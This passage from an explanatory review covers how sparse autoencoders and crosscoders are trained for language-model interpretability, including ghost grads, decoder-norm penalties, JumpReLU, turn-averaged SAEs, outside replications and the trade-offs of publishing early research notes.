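Instead of summing the norms of a feature's columns, Lindsey and colleagues could have joined the columns into one long vector and used its length. For a feature with a norm of 0.5 in each of four layers, the sum is 2, but the length of the joined vector is 1, the same as for a feature with a norm of 1 in a single layer. The sum therefore penalizes a feature more for being spread over many layers. Using the sum helps reveal features that belong to particular layers and keeps the loss comparable with the total for separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that the joined length gives a better trade-off between error and L0 across the whole model.

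On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features. But at large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach a given loss.

Researchers also use crosscoders to compare two models, with a separate decoder for each. Some features had no decoder direction in the original model, and researchers had suggested that fine-tuning introduced these concepts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced two problems with this approach to the L1 loss. The choice of penalty can therefore affect researchers' conclusions about a model, as well as how accurately they reconstruct its activations.

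### Starting from real data

RSS Parrot's list of the site's posts shows no other full recipe between January 2025 and early July 2026. Two later notes revise individual parts of the method.

The first, from October 2025, changes the starting weights. Both full recipes start the features in random directions, but a model's activations are not spread evenly in all directions. Anthropic's data point initialisation starts the features where activations are common. It picks one random activation x for each feature, subtracts the mean μ of the chosen activations, and mixes the result with a random vector r:

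w = s (x − μ) + (1 − s) r

The vectors w become the rows of the encoder, and the decoder starts as the encoder's transpose. The setting s ranges from 0, where the weights are purely random, to 1, where they are based only on data. The team used 0.8 for SAEs and 0.4 for crosscoders.

The team tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been pretrained. For the largest SAE, with 524,000 features, L0 fell by about 17% and MSE by about 4%. The drop in MSE is the more convincing gain, because L0 can change a lot with little change in the other metrics. The crosscoders, whose features each read one layer and reconstruct that layer and all later ones, improved much less, with L0 down by about 1% and MSE by about 2.3%. The team didn't report whether the features became easier to interpret.

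The team doesn't specify in the note how it scales the activations before mixing them with the random vectors, which come from a standard initialisation and have a length of around 1. If the activations are scaled to an average length of √n, as in both full recipes, that length is 64 for n = 4,096, and the data would far outweigh the random part at either value of s.

### Averaging over a turn

The most recent change, which Anthropic described in June 2026, is the turn-averaged SAE, which learns to reconstruct the average of the residual stream over all tokens in one user or assistant turn. An ordinary SAE produces a separate set of active features for every token, so a 500-token reply with an L0 of 100 gives a researcher 50,000 feature activations to look through, many of which reflect syntax or particular words. A turn-averaged SAE gives only about 100 active features for the same reply.

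The researchers trained a turn-averaged SAE and an ordinary one on the middle layer of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset of a million chatbot conversations. In one conversation, the assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features for that conversation concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is closer to what someone checking the model's behaviour would want to know.

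Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both SAEs on a set of turns. Given only the features active on a turn, it picked that turn out of a group of ten 74% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95% of the time with the ordinary one, whose features often point to specific phrases in the text. It chose the turn-averaged SAE's features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time.

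## What did outside groups do with the notes, and was it better than waiting for papers?

Outside researchers began using Anthropic's training advice within weeks, and some tested it more thoroughly than Anthropic had. The best-documented example is ghost grads, a remedy for dead features that Anthropic proposed in January 2024 and dropped in March. In April, Google DeepMind found a flaw in the method that also explained an odd result Anthropic had reported.

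### Ghost grads

The method trains dead features to predict whatever the rest of the SAE gets wrong. As Anthropic described it, each step starts with the usual reconstruction, which leaves an error r = x − x̂. A second pass then uses only the dead features, meaning those that have not activated for two million tokens. If s_i is the score of feature i before the activation function, the extra loss is:

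g = Σ_(dead i) exp(s_i) d_i

Ghost loss = c ‖ r − ½ (‖r‖ / ‖g‖) g ‖²

The factor ½ ‖r‖ / ‖g‖ scales the dead features' combined output to half the length of the error. The factor c makes the ghost loss equal in size to the ordinary reconstruction error. Training treats both factors as constants.

The exponential replaces ReLU, which gives a dead feature no gradient. Because an exponential is always positive and rising, a dead feature can contribute more only by raising its score. The scaled output is shorter than the error it has to match, so training usually favours a larger contribution. Over many steps, this raises the score until the feature activates again.

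Anthropic reported that the method left very few dead features, often none, and did at least as well as resampling for the same number of live features. It roughly doubled the compute needed to train an SAE, but the team thought this was often worthwhile for very large SAEs, where resampling left many features dead.

Joseph Bloom, then in a mentoring programme for safety researchers, was an early adopter of the notes. On 2 February 2024 he released SAEs for all 12 layers of the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with code. A week earlier, he had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with 50,000 features on a billion tokens. He could now get similar quality in three hours, with 25,000 features and 300 million tokens, and he gave much of the credit to ghost grads.

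Within a day, a reader found a bug in Bloom's code, which applied ReLU before the exponential. A dead feature's input to the ReLU is negative, so the ReLU output zero, the exponential always returned 1, and the encoder received no gradient. Ghost grads had not been working as intended, yet the SAEs were still quite good. Bloom investigated and concluded that the later layers had few dead features simply because he had made the dictionaries smaller. A corrected version reduced the number of dead features further.

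In February, Anthropic reported that its code had a bug too. It had marked every feature as dead for the first part of training, so ghost grads had applied to all of them. Removing the bug made the training loss worse. The team also narrowed its original claim, saying that ghost grads were a big improvement for one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones. In March, Anthropic withdrew the recommendation because, after other changes and bug fixes, the team no longer saw a meaningful benefit.

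Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own replication on 19 April. The team found that ghost grads beat training with no remedy for dead features, but typically recovered less of the loss than resampling did at a given L0. It traced the weakness to the scaling step, which always makes the dead features' combined output half the length of the error, however many features share it. A single dead feature has to supply all of that output, so it gets an enormous update. With k dead features, each one's update is proportional to 1/k.

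The team fixed this by multiplying the ghost loss by the fraction of features that are dead. With k dead features in a dictionary of m, each dead feature's update is then proportional to (1/k) × (k/m), or 1/m, which no longer depends on k. This made ghost grads competitive with resampling on models from one layer up to 2.8 billion parameters, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch.

The same reasoning explains why Anthropic's bug helped. Treating every feature as dead makes k as large as possible, which shrinks the oversized updates. In DeepMind's tests, the original loss worked better the longer all features were treated as dead, up to 100,000 steps. With the corrected loss, the length of this phase made little difference.

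Anthropic's January results presumably came from the code with the bug. If so, the published description left out a helpful step, and anyone who followed it exactly got a weaker method. Releasing the code would have prevented this, even if nobody had noticed the bug.

The idea stayed in use longer than the original version. Gao and colleagues used a similar loss in OpenAI's SAEs, but had only some of the dead features (typically the 512 with the highest scores) predict the error, and gave the loss a small fixed weight, typically 1/32. This added about 10% to the compute, whereas the original version doubled it. Up to 90% of features died in their tests without any remedy, compared with 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features. In their ablations, most of the reduction came from the combination of this loss and their encoder initialisation, which was the same as in Anthropic's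 April recipe.

### An outside test of the April penalty

Anthropic's team believed weighting the penalty by decoder norms was the most important change in the April 2024 recipe. Google DeepMind ran the closest thing to an independent check. Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced their gated SAEs in a post on 25 April 2024, and a reader asked in the comments whether the decoder columns needed a fixed length, given Anthropic's better results without one.

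Rajamanoharan, the paper's first author, replied that the team had tried Anthropic's penalty in gated SAEs. It removed the need for both fixed norms and resampling, and made the training loop much simpler. But the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was slightly worse than with the original L1 penalty. He added that this held only when comparing "like with like", using Anthropic's encoder initialisation and gradual increase in λ in both cases. Those two changes helped with either penalty.

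The JumpReLU paper published the comparison that July. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated SAEs with 131,072 features on the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 9B, using each penalty. Both versions used the encoder initialisation and the λ warm-up. They reached a similar trade-off, although only the L1 version used resampling. Even with resampling, about 40% of the L1 version's features were dead at one of the three layers tested.

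This weakens Anthropic's claim but doesn't refute it, because a gated SAE uses the penalty only to decide which features are active, and the penalty could have a larger effect in an ordinary SAE. But anyone who adopted the whole April recipe at once could easily have credited the penalty with gains that came from the initialisation and the warm-up. The evidence for the penalty is that it makes training simpler and helps keep features alive.

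### Which parts other groups adopted

Other groups adapted individual parts of the April recipe to their own designs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the weighted penalty only in the SAEs they compared with their own TopK SAEs. TopK SAEs don't need a norm constraint, but the group kept every decoder column at length one because this slightly lowered the error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also fixed the decoder norms of their JumpReLU SAEs, then found that removing the constraint made no difference to the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error.

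He, Shu and colleagues (2024) went further in *Llama Scope*, training 256 SAEs that covered every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They used TopK SAEs with no L1 penalty, but multiplied each feature's strength by its decoder norm before choosing the strongest features. This served the same purpose as Anthropic's weighting. It also avoided the gradient correction that fixed norms require, which they suspected of adding noise to the optimiser.

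Much of the rest of He and colleagues' setup matches the April note, including the starting biases, activation scaling and learning-rate decay. But they credited the decoder-norm idea to *Scaling Monosemanticity* rather than the note, so counting only citations to the notes understates the notes' influence.

### The slow start of the January 2025 recipe

The January 2025 recipe attracted far less attention. *Sparse but Wrong* needed JumpReLU SAEs, so a co-author tried the recipe later that year and reported on the forum LessWrong that it worked surprisingly well. He thought researchers had passed over it because it came without sample code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification. Two established libraries already had DeepMind's version of JumpReLU, and most practitioners preferred BatchTopK, a relative of TopK that is easier to train.

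He complained that DeepMind's version seemed broken for much of the run. L0 barely fell, and changing the sparsity coefficient appeared to do nothing until about a billion tokens into training. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to the coefficient and training needed much less data. It also worked on artificial data, where he had never got DeepMind's to work. On that data, Anthropic's SAEs tended to settle at the correct number of active features across a range of coefficients, though less reliably than L1 SAEs do. On Gemma-2-2b, they beat BatchTopK SAEs at detecting known concepts when L0 was high.

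This is one practitioner's experience, and he didn't publish a controlled comparison of the two JumpReLU methods. It also seems to conflict with DeepMind's own tests. Rajamanoharan reported that his team had tried applying the substitute gradient to other parameters as well as the thresholds, as Anthropic does, and that this worked less well than applying it only to the thresholds.

The difference may instead come from another part of the recipe, for example the width of the window in which a score can move its threshold. DeepMind scaled its activations to a typical length of 1 and used a window of 0.001, or 0.1% of that length. Anthropic uses a window of 2, which is about 3% of the average length for activations of 4,096 numbers, since its recipe scales those to an average length of 64. If the decoder norms are close to one, Anthropic's window is about 30 times wider relative to activation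 length. Rajamanoharan noted that with DeepMind's settings, hardly any activations in a batch fell inside the window, even for the most frequent features. That could make the thresholds slow to move, although he thought the SAEs trained well regardless. Anthropic's recipe also has a different penalty and an extra loss for silent features, and nobody has published a test that separates these effects.

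The author added the method to SAELens, so other researchers no longer had to work out the ambiguous details of the note for themselves.

### Corrections from readers

Replications sometimes led Anthropic to re-examine its own results. Shortly after *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, Nanda (2023) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on an open one-layer model for *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. About 60% of the features activated on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction, though their decoder directions had little in common. An SAE trained from a different random start learned the same encoder direction. When Nanda forced the features away from the shared direction, they clustered around a new one.

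A commenter on his post suggested that these features were on their way to dying and had converged on whichever direction made them activate least. In February 2024, Anthropic offered a similar but more specific explanation. If a feature never becomes useful, training pushes its activation down every time it activates, which drives most of its encoder weights to zero. The exceptions are its weights on a few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Because the 2023 recipe subtracted a fixed vector from the activations, the encoder received a steady nonzero value for each of these neurons. Weights of the opposite sign turned that value into an extra negative bias, which kept the feature silent. The same neurons could provide this bias for every failing feature, so the features' encoder directions converged. Anthropic concluded that the cluster was just a result of the L1 penalty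 killing features before they learned a useful direction.

Nanda and Bloom had both published their code and weights, which made their results easy to check. One reader who tested Bloom's SAEs found that they made GPT-2's predictions far worse than Bloom had reported. Another traced the discrepancy to text longer than 128 tokens, the length Bloom had used in training.

Readers correct finished papers too. Days after the gated SAE paper appeared, Sam Marks pointed out a mistake in its formula for measuring shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected the equations and a graph, with little effect on the results. Tom Conerly, who helped write Anthropic's April note, helped find errors in the JumpReLU paper's pseudo-code. Later, a reader pointed out earlier work that Anthropic's October 2025 note on data point initialisation had missed. All three cases involved open discussion among people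 working on the same problem.

### Publishing early or waiting

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted Anthropic's format for its April 2024 update, which it described as inspired by Anthropic's "excellent monthly updates". The update contained work that did not yet meet the team's bar for a paper. The team tried to state how confident it was in each result and expected some to be wrong. One section described a failed attempt to study SAEs on small artificial models, so that others wouldn't waste time on the same approach. Another reported that SAEs trained with a high L0 learned better dictionaries, even for use at a low L0. Gao and colleagues independently found a closely related result two months later. DeepMind used the format again in 2025 to report negative results with SAEs.

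The case for early notes is strongest for findings like these, which might otherwise never be published. Anthropic acknowledges this about some of its own items in its disclaimer, and the failed tanh experiment of February 2024 is a good example. But negative results can become outdated while the training recipe is still changing, as that one did within six months.

The notes' speed was a smaller advantage than one might expect, because papers could follow quickly. Anthropic's long paper on Claude 3 Sonnet came out only a month after the April recipe. The gated SAE work went from blog post to paper in two weeks, including rerunning all the experiments, according to one of the paper's authors. But both teams had the staff and the motivation to write a paper. Nobody turned the January 2025 recipe into one, so groups that waited for a paper might never have seen it.

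The main drawback was that outsiders worked on methods that Anthropic was already abandoning. Anthropic withdrew ghost grads a month before DeepMind published its tests of the method. The same thing happened with β1, a setting of the Adam optimiser that controls how long past gradients influence its updates. Anthropic recommended changing it in February 2024 and retracted the advice in March. DeepMind tested the advice, found that a β1 of zero sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference, and kept it. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues still saw a slight benefit from values below the usual 0.9. Anthropic's reversal was right for its own setup at the time, but not necessarily for everyone else's.

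OpenAI's paper shows what a more finished publication can add. Gao and colleagues released code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and a tool for viewing features. They tested their initialisation, biases and decoder normalisation separately, so a reader can see which ones matter. But they also relied on Anthropic's notes for their dead-feature loss, one of their two scaling methods, and the penalty and warm-up in their GPT-4 baselines, and would have had less to build on if Anthropic had held these back. A full paper also doesn't guarantee that a method is easy to use, as the trouble with DeepMind's JumpReLU training suggests.

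On this record, Anthropic was right to publish early, because most of the harm came from what the notes left out, not from their timing. A short note can include working code, one run of the old recipe for comparison, and a list of the models the team tried. Anthropic did some of this in February 2024, when it said it was confident in ghost grads on one-layer models but had doubts about larger ones. It also put notices on the January and February pages saying that its views had changed. Publishing SAE training code would take more work, but it doesn't have to reveal anything about Claude. The team could demonstrate the code on an open model, as it did in June 2026 with its turn-averaged SAE on Qwen.
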